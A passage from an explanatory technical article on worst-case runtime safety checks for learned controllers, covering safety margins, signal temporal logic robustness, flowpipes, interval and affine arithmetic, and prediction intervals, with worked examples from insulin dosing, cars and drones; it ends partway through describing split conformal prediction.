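# Worst-case safety checks on the predicted states of a learned controller

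## What is a worst-case safety check, and where does it sit in the control loop?

An automatic controller measures a system, computes a response and acts, many times an hour or many times a second. An artificial pancreas takes glucose readings from a sensor under a diabetic patient's skin and sets the rate of an insulin pump. A lane-keeping system takes camera images and turns a steering wheel. Engineers used to write the rule that turns readings into actions by hand, and for many devices they still do. A learned controller gets its rule from data or trial and error. The rule is often a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to check one by one. It may perform better on average than a hand-written rule but still occasionally take an action that injures someone.

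A worst-case safety check is a second program that guards against unsafe actions by the learned controller while the system runs. Before an action takes effect, the program predicts the range of states that could follow and finds the least safe one. If that state is unsafe, the program hands control to a simpler or more cautious controller.

Insulin dosing shows why a worst-case safety check can be useful. In Type 1 diabetes, the pancreas produces little or no insulin. Too large a dose pushes blood glucose below 70 milligrams per deciliter (hypoglycemia), and too small a dose lets it rise above 180 (hyperglycemia). Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) built such a check around these two limits in *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*.

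### State, action and safety margin

The state is the set of quantities that affect what happens next. For a car, these are its position, heading and speed. For a patient, they are the glucose level and, ideally, the insulin still active in the body and the food still in the gut. The action is whatever the controller sets, such as a steering angle or a dose. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t)$, where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the action at time step $t$. Real systems depart from any such formula, for example when a patient eats a snack or a road gets wet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that safety guarantees derived from the formula are invalid once the departure is large.

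A safety margin turns a state into one number. A positive margin means that the state is safe, a negative margin means that it is unsafe, and the size gives the distance to the limit. For the lower glucose limit the margin is the reading minus 70, so a reading of 95 has a margin of +25 and a reading of 62 has a margin of −8. For the upper limit it is 180 minus the reading, and where both limits apply, the smaller number counts. Hobbs and colleagues treat two aircraft in formation the same way: the distance between them minus 30 meters must never fall below zero. The notion is older than most learned controllers. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, defined the safety margin as the shortest distance between normal operating states and states that cause damage or injury, and gave the distance to a cliff's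 edge as an example. (A margin of exactly zero is a matter of taste. Hobbs and colleagues count it as safe, while Dong and colleagues count it as a violation, because their requirement is "above 70" and a reading of 70 is not above 70.)

### One control cycle

Suppose that a learned controller runs an insulin pump and acts every few minutes. One cycle with the check in place goes as follows.

1. The sensor delivers a reading, which becomes part of the current state.
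2. The learned controller proposes an action, for instance a rate of background insulin.
3. A predictor computes where glucose could go if the pump carried out that action. For each coming time step it returns a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability such as 90%. The sequence of intervals is a flowpipe, and all the glucose curves that fit inside it make up the uncertainty set. The number of time steps is the horizon: with the 3-minute steps that Dong and colleagues simulate, 20 steps reach an hour ahead.
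4. The check computes the safety margin at the least safe point of the uncertainty set. This number is the worst-case margin.
5. If the worst-case margin is positive, the pump carries out the proposed action. If it is negative, an override fires: the check replaces or alters the action, and a fallback controller acts instead, for instance by suspending insulin when low glucose threatens. Then the next reading arrives.

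According to Hobbs and colleagues, such a mechanism must first keep the system within its constraints and, subject to that, stay as close as possible to the proposed action. An override can therefore be milder than a full handover. Dong and colleagues, for example, reduce background insulin to 80% of its default when the worst-case margin against the lower limit is between −20 and 0, and stop it below −20. Unlike in the cycle above, their neural network only predicts, and a conventional controller computes the doses from body weight, meals and glucose. This difference does not affect the check, which uses the controller's output and does not depend on how the controller computes it.

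Without the fifth step, the program would only raise an alarm. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction by requiring runtime assurance to include both a backup controller and a condition for switching to it.

Designers can also put the check elsewhere in the loop. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a post-shield, which overwrites the controller's unsafe actions, from a pre-shield, which gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. The cycle above is a post-shield, which is generally easier to add to a finished controller. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a study of small drones that must keep their distance while satellite navigation is poor, uses the same worst-case computation in two ways and compares them. One corrects the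 actions of an already trained controller, and the other alters the observations it receives.

In any of these positions, if the check uses the same sensor as the controller, a sensor fault affects both. *Towards Safe World Models* gives the example of a corrupted camera stream that feeds both the controller and the check. Similarly, if a glucose sensor reads 30 mg/dL too high, the dose and the prediction are both based on the wrong value, and the worst-case margin may be well above zero when the patient's glucose is already low.

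### Why a single best guess is not enough

If the predictor's best guess for glucose half an hour from now is 78 mg/dL, the margin is +8, and a check that used only this number would allow the dose. If the predictor instead returns an interval from 64 to 92, centered on 78, the margin ranges from −6 to +22. The worst-case margin is −6, so the override fires. With a narrower interval of 74 to 82 around the same best guess, the worst-case margin would be +4 and the dose would pass. The outcome depends on the interval's width as well as its center, and a single best guess doesn't show the width.

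Dong and colleagues give an example of a flowpipe in which the prediction deteriorates. At one time step the interval is 60 to 80, with margins from −10 to +10, so the true value could be above or below the limit. At a later step the interval is 40 to 65, with margins from −30 to −5, so every value is below the limit. The worst-case margin of the whole flowpipe is −30.

"Worst case" here means the worst state inside the predicted intervals, which don't include every possible state. An accurate 90% interval misses the true value one time in ten. When the concern is low glucose, a miss is harmless if glucose ends up above the interval, but if it ends up below, it is lower than the supposed worst case. The share of true values that fall inside the interval is called its coverage. Conformal prediction, which sets the interval's width from a predictor's errors on held-out data, is one way to raise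 coverage to the stated level. Simply widening the intervals also raises coverage, but it causes more overrides. An interval from 40 to 400 would almost always contain the true value, but the check would then block every dose.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the same reasoning to a range of possible safety values instead of a range of states. Their filter switches from the ordinary controller to a learned safe one when that range indicates possible danger. They describe the result as a soft guarantee, which limits how often the range is wrong in the long run but does not rule out an accident.

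### Requirements that run over time

A limit of 70 applies to a moment, while most medical requirements concern a stretch of time. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements, which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. It joins numerical comparisons to operators such as "always," "eventually" and "until," each with a time window. Two requirements on glucose show how it works:

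- "Always above 70": at every moment of the next hour, glucose is above 70 mg/dL.
- "Back in range within 30 minutes": at some moment in the next 30 minutes, glucose lies between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

The requirement "always above 70" fails if glucose drops to 70 or below even once. "Back in range within 30 minutes" is met if glucose is in range at any moment in those 30 minutes, even if it leaves again right after. To require that glucose also stays in range, an "always" condition can be nested inside the "within 30 minutes" condition. Maler and Ničković give an example from electronics, where a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300.

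Originally, an STL formula could only be true or false. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, credit Fages and Rizk, and Fainekos and Pappas, with adding a numerical score to temporal logic, called the robustness degree. For a single comparison, the score is the safety margin. For "always" it is the lowest margin in the window, and for "eventually" it is the highest. If glucose readings over the next hour are 112, 96, 84, 79 and 88, "always above 70" scores +9, from the reading of 79. If readings over 30 minutes are 214, 201, 188 and 171, "back in range within 30 minutes" also scores +9, because 171 is 9 below the upper limit of 180. If the last reading were 186, the score would be −6.

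The sign of the score shows whether the curve meets the requirement, and its size shows how much the curve can change without altering that result. If a curve scores +9, any curve that stays less than 9 mg/dL from it at every moment also meets the requirement. The score doesn't measure harm, because it depends on the value at a single moment. A three-minute dip to 65 and a whole night at 65 both score −5 against "always above 70." Bartocci and colleagues list variants that also account for timing or averages.

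When the prediction is a flowpipe instead of a single curve, Dong and colleagues compute a range of scores. The lower end of the range is the worst-case margin. If it is positive, every curve inside the flowpipe meets the requirement.

### Origins in runtime assurance and robust control

The practice of backing up an untrusted controller with a trusted one comes from runtime assurance. Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, to let factories install new control software without stopping production. It had little to do with machine learning. They describe a plant whose manager refused a proven improvement partly because the last code change had shut down the whole process. With a simple, reliable controller ready to take over, engineers could try new software on a running plant.

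Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, states a rule close to the modern check. The system rejects any command that might take it outside its stability margin and assumes every other command is acceptable. One of his examples is a pump that lets surgical patients give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the system as a whole still has to be safe. Another is the Boeing 777, whose complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the well-understood control laws of the 747, can handle.

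Runtime assurance has already saved at least one pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, a student in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system overrode a human pilot, but its architecture would be the same if the controller were a neural network.

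The worst-case part of the check comes from its second ancestor, robust control. Robust control adds a disturbance to the dynamics, $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t, w_t)$, where $w_t$ might be a gust of wind or an unannounced meal. The designer specifies a set of disturbances to plan for, and the controller must keep the system within its limits for every one of them. Könighofer and colleagues describe a version of this as a two-player game in which the environment always makes the most damaging move. They note that this view does not distinguish likely events from improbable ones and may be overly conservative.

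Like robust control, a worst-case check on predicted states considers the worst case in a set of possible outcomes, but the set comes from a different source. In robust control, an engineer assumes a bound on the disturbance, and the guarantee is absolute if the bound is true. Here, the set comes from a predictor and its record of past errors, so the guarantee is statistical at best. This approach suits a patient whose physiology nobody can bound in advance.

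### How the check differs from training penalties and prior verification

Safety penalties act on the learned controller during training. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind many learned controllers, designers can subtract reward for unsafe actions or add a separate cost with a limit on it. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish both from blocking actions at runtime. A penalty makes unsafe actions rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained controller will never choose one, and it can't block an unsafe action before it reaches the pump.

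Verification before deployment tries to show that the controller meets its requirements in all the conditions it will face. This would be a stronger result than a runtime check provides, but Hobbs and colleagues observe that neural networks are often too complex to verify this way. Bartocci and colleagues point out that proving that a system satisfies an STL formula is undecidable even for simple classes of systems, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, whereas scoring one given signal takes time proportional to its length. A runtime check considers only one state, one proposed action and one horizon at a time, and repeats every cycle.

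Some verification in advance is still necessary, but in many designs it shifts from the learned controller to the check and the fallback controller, which are usually simpler and need no new proof each time engineers retrain the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. Any guarantee also holds only relative to the model behind the predictions, as Könighofer and colleagues stress for shields. If a glucose predictor does not account for exercise, the lowest glucose level it computes for a patient who has just gone for a run may be well above the lowest level the patient could actually reach.

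## How is the smallest safety margin over a set of predicted states computed?

In step 4 of the control cycle, the check computes the smallest safety margin over the set of possible states. For a single glucose interval and a lower limit of 70, this means subtracting 70 from the lower end of the interval. If the state has several components, or the margin both rises and falls within the set, the smallest value may be harder to find. Some methods compute it exactly and others approximate it. If the approximation is too high, the check can pass an unsafe action, and if it is too low, the check can override a safe one.

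### Linear margins

A linear margin is a weighted sum of the state's components minus a constant, $h(x) = a \cdot x - b$. Suppose, ignoring food, that each unit of insulin still active in a patient's body will lower glucose by another 40 mg/dL. A patient with glucose $G$ and active insulin $I$ will then end up at $G - 40I$. The margin against the lower limit of 70 mg/dL is $G - 40I - 70$, so $a = (1, -40)$ and $b = 70$.

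If the predictor returns a separate interval for each component, the set of states is a box. Let glucose lie between 140 and 160 and active insulin between 1.3 and 1.7 units. At the center of the box, the margin is 150 − 60 − 70 = +20. Because the margin is a sum, the worst case combines the worse end of each interval, which here means low glucose and high active insulin. Lowering glucose by its half-width of 10 costs 10, and raising insulin by its half-width of 0.2 costs 40 × 0.2 = 8. The worst-case margin is therefore 20 − 18 = +2. For any linear margin over a box with center $c$ and half-widths $r_i$,

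$$\min_{x \in \text{box}} h(x) = a \cdot c - b - \sum_i |a_i|\, r_i .$$

The formula has absolute values because the sign of a weight only determines which end of the interval is worse.

The set can also be a ball, which contains every state within some distance $C$ of the best guess. In a ball, the components can't all be at their worst at once, because they share a total distance of $C$. The margin falls fastest in the direction opposite to $a$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no other move of length $C$ lowers it further:

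$$\min_{x \in \text{ball}} h(x) = a \cdot c - b - \lVert a \rVert\, C ,$$

where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Take a car near a wall, with the margin $0.6x + 0.8y - 2$. The weights have length 1, so the margin is the distance to the wall in meters. If the predicted position is (3, 4), the margin at the center is 3. A ball of radius 0.5 gives a worst-case margin of 2.5, and a box with half-widths of 0.5 gives 3 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 2.3. The box's result is lower because its corners stick out beyond the ball.

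*pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich et al., 2025) uses ellipsoids, which can be long in the directions where the prediction is uncertain and short elsewhere. If the ellipsoid consists of the points $c + Mu$ with $\lVert u \rVert \le 1$, the amount to subtract is $\lVert M^{\top} a \rVert$. The worst state is the point of the ellipsoid nearest the wall or, if the wall cuts through the ellipsoid, the point farthest behind the wall.

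The weights may also be uncertain. Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions*, allow an interval for each weight and for the constant. If a unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 35 to 45 mg/dL, the worst case becomes 140 − 45 × 1.7 − 70 = −6.5, and an action that passed with a margin of +2 now triggers an override.

### Margins with other shapes

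A margin is monotone if it only rises or only falls as each component grows. Its smallest value over a box occurs when each component is at the end of its interval that gives the lower margin. For example, "glucose minus 70" is smallest at the lower end of the glucose interval.

Checking only the ends of a prediction interval misses the smallest margin when it lies between them. In *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ma, Stankovic and colleagues (2020) show a margin that is positive at both ends but negative at a point inside. For example, suppose an obstacle stands 50 meters along a road, the margin is the car's distance to it minus 2 meters, and the predictor puts the car somewhere between 45 and 56 meters. The margins at the two ends are +3 and +4, but a car at 50 meters has hit the obstacle and has a margin of −2. Ma and colleagues therefore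 run a minimization algorithm over the whole interval.

The distance to an obstacle is a convex function, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of such a function is also its global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps reducing the distance ends at the smallest value, wherever in the box or ball it starts. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) note in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* that this makes the computation efficient, although the check may have to repeat it for every time step and every margin.

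Some convex margins can be minimized without a search. Baird and colleagues give a rule for a circular obstacle at the origin, where the margin is $x^2 + y^2$ minus a constant. For each coordinate, the smallest possible square is 0 if the interval contains 0, and otherwise the square of the end nearer to 0. Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 2 meters, so the constant is 4, and $x$ lies between 1.5 and 3 and $y$ between −1.5 and 2. The rule gives a smallest margin of 2.25 + 0 − 4 = −1.75. The lowest margin at any corner is +0.5, so a program that checked only the corners would wrongly declare the box safe.

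Checking the corners of a box is enough when the margin is concave, meaning that its graph bulges upward, because along any straight line, a concave function is lowest at one of the ends. Baird and colleagues monitor a small blimp with a speed limit of 2 meters per second, so the margin is 2 minus the speed, and they allow an error of 0.075 in each of the three velocity components. If all three readings are 1.0, the speed is 1.73 and the margin is +0.27. At the worst corner, all three are 1.075 and the margin is +0.14. The number of corners doubles with each component, from 8 for three components to 65,536 for the 16 states of the simulated F-16 that Lindemann and colleagues use, but in practice most margins involve only a few components. The margin for keeping glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL is the smaller of two linear margins, so it is also concave, and checking the two ends of a glucose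 interval is enough.

Krasowski and colleagues can compute the minimum exactly for linear and quadratic margins, which they say cover most common requirements. For a margin that is harder to minimize, they suggest adding the quantity that causes the difficulty to the state, so that the predictor gives a range for it directly.

### A lower bound when the exact minimum is too hard

A check can do without the exact minimum if it has a number that is certainly no higher. Let $L$ be the margin's Lipschitz constant, the most that the margin can change when the state moves by one unit of distance. Every state in a ball of radius $C$ is at most $C$ from the center, so

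$$\min_{x \in \text{ball}} h(x) \ge h(c) - L\,C .$$

Lindemann and colleagues use this bound for margins that are not convex. It requires evaluating the margin only once, at the best guess. For linear margins, $L = \lVert a \rVert$ and the bound is exact. For others it can be loose, because the margin may not fall at its steepest rate all the way to the edge of the ball. In the circular obstacle example, if the best guess is 3 meters from the obstacle's center and the ball has a radius of 0.5 meters, the margin $x^2 + y^2 - 4$ changes fastest at the far edge of the ball, by 7 per meter. The bound is 5 − 7 × 0.5 = 1.5, while the true minimum, at a distance of 2.5 meters, is 2.25.

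The bound is unsafe if $L$ is too small, which is an easy mistake to make with the distance between two objects. Lindemann and colleagues give the example margin $\lVert \zeta_1 - \zeta_2 \rVert - 0.5$, where $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are two positions, and state that its Lipschitz constant is one. This is correct if one position is known, since moving the other by 1 meter changes the distance by at most 1 meter. If both positions are uncertain, they form a single joint state, and errors of $e_1$ and $e_2$ in the two positions give a joint error with Euclidean length $\sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2}$. If each object moves a distance $s$ toward the other, the gap shrinks by $2s$, but the joint state moves by only $\sqrt{s^2 + s^2} = \sqrt{2}\,s$. The constant is therefore $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, because this ratio is $\sqrt{2}$ and no other pair of moves can exceed it, given that $e_1 + e_2 \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{e_1^2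 + e_2^2}$.

Using $L = 1$ instead of $L = \sqrt{2}$ can change whether an action passes. Suppose the predictor puts two drones 1.8 meters apart with a joint radius of 1 meter, so the margin at the center is 1.3. The bound is +0.3 with $L = 1$, and the action passes, but it is −0.11 with $L = \sqrt{2}$, and the action fails. It should fail, because a joint error of 1 meter can bring the drones within half a meter of each other. If the predictor gives each drone its own ball, the check subtracts the sum of the two radii. The mistake of using $L = 1$ doesn't affect the experiments of Lindemann and colleagues, which concern the altitude of one aircraft and the lane position of one car.

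### Sampling errs on one side, interval arithmetic on the other

A program could also draw random states from the set, compute the margin of each and keep the lowest. This works for any margin, but the result is never lower than the true minimum and is usually higher. In the box of glucose and active insulin above, the true minimum is +2, at a single corner, but the lowest margin among 100 random points is typically about +4. If the glucose interval is shifted down by 3, the true minimum becomes −1. Only one state in 640 is then unsafe, and 100 random points include no unsafe state about 86% of the time. Sampling gets worse with more components, because the chance that a random point falls in the worst tenth of every interval drops from 1 in 100 with two components to 1 in $10^{16}$ with sixteen.

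In *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, Lin, Li and Althoff (2023) simulate many possible trajectories of a car and count how often a condition such as "in the same lane" keeps its current truth value. This gives a frequency rather than a smallest margin, so a rare but fatal trajectory barely changes it. They found that this took a lot of computation and gave noisy results, so they trained a statistical model to estimate the frequency instead.

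Interval arithmetic errs in the opposite direction, by underestimating the minimum. It replaces each operation in a formula with a version that takes intervals and returns an interval containing the result for every combination of inputs. To add two intervals, for example, it adds their lower ends and adds their upper ends. Baird and colleagues call the resulting function a natural inclusion function. The lower end of the interval it returns is never above the true minimum, so it is safe to use, but it can be far below. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, show why with the expression $x - x$, which is always 0. If $x$ lies between −10 and 10, interval arithmetic returns −20 to 20, because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as if they could have different values.

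Interval arithmetic can turn a safe prediction into an override when a variable occurs more than once in a formula, because it treats each occurrence as independent. Suppose a controller's correction closes half of the gap between glucose $G$ and a target of 100, so that glucose ends at $G - 0.5(G - 100)$. If $G$ lies between 70 and 130, the correction lies between −15 and +15, and interval arithmetic puts the final level between 55 and 145, with a worst-case margin of −15 against the limit of 70. But a level of 55 would require $G$ to be 70 in one place and 130 in the other. Rewriting the formula as $0.5G + 50$, where $G$ occurs only once, gives a range of 85 to 115 and a worst-case margin of +15.

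Formulas with dozens of terms are hard to rewrite by hand. Finkbeiner and colleagues use affine arithmetic, which gives each source of error its own symbol. They write the uncertain value as $100 + 30\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and keep $\epsilon$ throughout the computation. The correction becomes $15\epsilon$, the final level $100 + 15\epsilon$, and the worst case is again 85. If every reading has its own error, the number of symbols, and therefore the memory needed, grows as long as the program runs. They show that for many requirements the program can merge symbols without losing precision, for instance by replacing $5\epsilon_1 + 5\epsilon_2$ with $10\epsilon'$ when neither original symbol occurs elsewhere.

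Plain interval arithmetic can give a wider interval than the exact one, and how much wider depends on the formula. Baird and colleagues measured the difference on a simulated object that moves along a line under small disturbances. The interval was exact at 107 of 119 time steps and at most 10% wider than the exact one at 116. Interval arithmetic took 0.0014 seconds on average, compared with 0.015 for the exact computation. These figures come from one simple system with only a few margins and don't apply to a formula that uses the same uncertain quantity many times.

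### From one time step to a flowpipe

Ma and colleagues define a flowpipe as one prediction interval for each time step, and a curve belongs to the flowpipe if each of its values lies inside the interval for that step. Their logic, Signal Temporal Logic with Uncertainty (STL-U), extends Signal Temporal Logic from single curves to flowpipes. It originally gave only yes-or-no answers, and Dong and colleagues added the scores. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) uses "flowpipe" in an earlier sense, for a tube of states that a program computes from a system's equations, allowing for numerical errors and uncertain parameters.

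An STL-U score is an interval $[l, u]$, where $l$ is the worst case and $u$ the best. The program first finds the range of the margin at each time step with the methods above, then combines the ranges as follows.

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| a single comparison, such as "above 70" | lowest and highest margin over that step's interval |
| not A | $[-u_A, -l_A]$ |
| A and B | $[\min(l_A, l_B), \min(u_A, u_B)]$ |
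| A or B | $[\max(l_A, l_B), \max(u_A, u_B)]$ |
| always A | lowest $l_A$ and lowest $u_A$ in the time window |
| eventually A | highest $l_A$ and highest $u_A$ in the time window |

These are the ordinary STL rules applied to both ends of the interval, except that "not" also swaps the ends, because the worst case for a requirement is the best case for its opposite. Baird and colleagues use the same rules and prove that every curve inside the flowpipe has a score between $l$ and $u$. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the flowpipe's length. Ma and colleagues checked 130,000 flowpipes in about 281 seconds, or roughly 2 milliseconds each.

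In the example by Dong and colleagues from the previous section, glucose intervals of 60 to 80 and, later, 40 to 65 gave margins of [−10, +10] and [−30, −5]. The score for "always above 70" takes the smaller of the two lower ends, −10 and −30, and the smaller of the two upper ends, +10 and −5, which gives [−30, −5]. Earlier steps, where glucose is higher, don't affect the score. The upper end of −5 means that even the most favorable curve in the flowpipe falls 5 mg/dL below the limit, because glucose is at most 65 at the later step. For "above 70 at one of these two steps," the score would be [−10, +10], with both ends coming from the earlier step.

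### Strong and weak satisfaction

Ma and colleagues say that a flowpipe satisfies a requirement strongly if every curve in it meets the requirement, and weakly if at least one does. Dong and colleagues prove that a flowpipe satisfies the requirement strongly if the lower end of its score is above zero, and weakly if the upper end is. The flowpipe in the example violates "always above 70" in both senses. If the prediction had stopped at the earlier step, with a score of [−10, +10], the flowpipe would have satisfied the requirement weakly but not strongly. Baird and colleagues give such a case a third truth value, "undefined," because the prediction doesn't show whether the requirement will be met.

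A check that overrides the controller whenever the worst-case margin is negative requires strong satisfaction, so it overrides in undefined cases as well as in definite violations. Ma and colleagues recommend strong satisfaction for strict requirements such as safety, and weak satisfaction for softer goals such as saving energy.

The program also computes the highest confidence level at which the flowpipe still strongly satisfies the requirement. If the prediction for a step is a bell curve centered on 78 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 8, the limit of 70 is one standard deviation from the center. The highest permissible level for that step is then about 68%, the share of the curve that an interval centered on 78 can cover before it reaches the limit. The program takes the lowest level among the steps for an "always" requirement and the highest for an "eventually" requirement. A designer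 who can't decide between 90% and 95% intervals can use this number instead of a margin, although it is accurate only if the predicted bell curve is.

The plain-language definitions of strong and weak satisfaction are slightly simpler than the formal ones, which evaluate each part of a requirement separately. For example, "above 70 or below 75" is true of every number. Over an interval from 60 to 80, "above 70" has a worst case of −10 and "below 75" has a worst case of −5, so the rule for "or" gives a lower end of −5 and strong satisfaction fails. The true worst case is +2.5, at 72.5. The rule gives a lower figure because, as with $x - x$, it combines a value of 60 in one half of the requirement with a value of 80 in the other.

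### What separate intervals leave out

A flowpipe gives the range of values at each step but not how the value at one step relates to the value at the next. A patient whose glucose is at the top of the interval ten minutes from now will probably still be near the top at thirteen minutes. But the flowpipe also includes curves that jump from the top of one interval to the bottom of the next, which no real patient's glucose does.

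For "always," this does not change the worst-case margin as long as the condition concerns one state at a time. The worst case is then the lowest margin that any possible curve reaches at any step. A program can first find the lowest margin on each curve or at each step, and the lowest of those results is the same either way. Only the range at each step matters, so the worst-case margin of −30 in the glucose example is exact if some real curve reaches 40. The same holds for "and," which also takes a minimum.

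"Eventually" takes a maximum over time, so the result can depend on whether this is done before or after taking the minimum over the predicted states. Suppose a patient with low glucose takes sugar tablets, and the requirement is a reading above 70 after 20 or 40 minutes. Only two courses are possible: with fast absorption the readings are 85 and then 66, and with slow absorption they are 66 and then 85. Both meet the requirement with a score of +15. However, the flowpipe has an interval of 66 to 85 at each step, so it includes a curve with 66 at both, and the lower end of the score is −4. The check therefore overrides the controller even though that curve can't occur. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of safe approximations, which can be inconclusive when the true answer is already determined.

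Even for an "always" requirement, the computed margin is imprecise if the condition compares two steps. Suppose glucose must never fall by more than 10 mg/dL between readings, and its predicted interval is 90 to 110 at both steps. If the uncertainty comes entirely from a constant sensor offset, the true fall is 0 and the margin is +10. But treating the intervals separately allows a fall from 110 to 90, which gives a margin of −10. To avoid this, a designer can make the change in glucose part of the state and have the predictor give it its own interval.

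In all these cases the worst-case margin comes out too low, which is safe. The best-case margin comes out too high. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose distance sensor has an unknown but constant offset as well as random noise, a distinction they take from their earlier paper, *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (2022). A monitor that checks each time step separately finds no violation, because at every step some value of the offset makes the position acceptable. But the first point of the path is acceptable only if the offset is positive, which the fifth point rules out. No single offset keeps the robot within its limits throughout, and only an analysis of the whole path reveals the violation. A monitor that accepts weak satisfaction can therefore pass a system that is certainly in violation.

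Krasowski and colleagues tested how much using separate sets widens the score range for a simulated four-rotor drone. The drone had to rise above 0.85 meters within the first second and stay there, never exceed 1.5 meters, and always keep either its speed or its rotation low. Some widening is expected because this requirement contains both an "eventually" and an "or." The score range was [0.0350, 0.1305] with a separate set for each step and [0.0631, 0.1195] when they scored whole simulated flights. The narrower range also had a stronger guarantee. The probability that a new flight falls outside it is at most about 2%, compared with 9% for the wider range. Part of the difference may come from the ellipsoids, which can include states that no simulated flight reached. Both worst cases were positive in this test, so the verdict was the same.

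Evaluating the separate sets took 0.4 seconds, while evaluating whole flights took 6.6 seconds, most of it spent generating new samples. If the minimum height changes to 0.95 meters, Krasowski and colleagues can reuse the same sets, whereas the other method needs new scores. Lindemann and colleagues add that separate sets show which part of a requirement is in danger, which can help in choosing a response.

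Lindemann and colleagues also found that separate regions for each step gave lower worst-case margins than a single bound on the score. They tested this on the simulated F-16, which had to stay above 750 meters for the next 200 time steps, or 2 seconds. The margins were lower because the regions were wider. All 200 regions had to hold at once with 95% probability, which the method ensures by letting each region miss only once in 4,000 times. Impossible combinations of states can't be the reason here, because the altitude requirement applies to each state separately.

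Other methods keep the link between steps by using the system's dynamics. In *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022) compute in advance the states from which the system can still meet the requirement, then check whether the current state is one of them. Their monitor recognizes some violations and successes earlier than monitors without a model. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) extends the idea to requirements with one time condition inside another, and counts a state as feasible only if the system can get from it to a feasible state at the next step. This excludes the impossible jumps that a flowpipe allows. However, Yu and colleagues assume the dynamics are known, which is more reasonable for a robot than for a patient.

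## Where do the prediction intervals come from, and what do they guarantee?

Errors in the prediction intervals carry over to the worst-case margin, even if the program computes the minimum exactly. For example, if the lower end of a glucose interval is 10 mg/dL too high, the worst-case margin is also 10 mg/dL too high. Some methods derive the interval's width from the predictor itself or from assumptions about the system. Others use the predictor's errors on data not used to train it.

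### Intervals from the predictor or from assumptions

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a neural network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. If the random switching continues after training, the same input gives a slightly different prediction each time. An engineer can run the network 30 times on the same input and calculate a prediction interval from the spread of the results. If the predictions for glucose in half an hour average 88 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 6, going 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average gives an interval of 76 to 100 mg/dL, with a nominal coverage of 95%.

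This procedure doesn't compare the spread with the network's actual errors. A higher dropout rate usually widens the interval, and the engineer chooses the rate, sometimes by tuning it to the safety requirement. The spread reflects only how much the prediction depends on the missing units. For example, all 30 runs may predict 88 for a patient who is about to eat an unannounced snack.

An ensemble consists of several networks, each trained from a different random start or on a different sample of the data. Their predictions tend to differ on inputs unlike the training data, so their spread is a useful warning. But if no training record includes exercise, the predictions may all be wrong in the same way for a patient who goes for a run. *TRACE-CRC* (2026), a paper on predicting the state of radio channels, describes ensemble batch prediction intervals, which combine an ensemble with a record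 of its errors and update that record during operation.

To use a Gaussian process, the engineer specifies how much a quantity varies and how strongly its values at different times are correlated, and assumes that the values jointly follow a bell curve. Suppose a patient's glucose varies around its usual level with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, and the engineer assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the level now and the level in half an hour. Given the present level, the prediction has a standard deviation of $30\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 18$ mg/dL, so the 95% interval extends 35 mg/dL to either side. If the assumptions are correct, this interval covers 95% of true values. If the true correlation is 0.5, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 27.5 mg/dL, and the same interval covers only 80%. Alvarez, Sesia and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time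 Trajectories under Random Sampling*, object to Gaussian processes because these models impose strong assumptions about structure and require a prior distribution.

### Intervals from held-out errors

Held-out data are records that the engineer kept out of training. They are necessary because a network usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data. The simplest rule is to use the largest held-out error as the radius of every future interval. If nothing distinguishes the next error from the $n$ held-out ones, each of the $n+1$ errors is equally likely to be the largest. The next error therefore exceeds all the others with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, which is 1% for 99 held-out errors.

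With this rule, the engineer can't choose the probability of a miss, and a single unusually large error can make every interval very wide. Conformal prediction generalizes the rule. Lindemann and colleagues use a version called split conformal prediction, which works as follows.

1. Train the predictor and choose a miss probability $\delta$.
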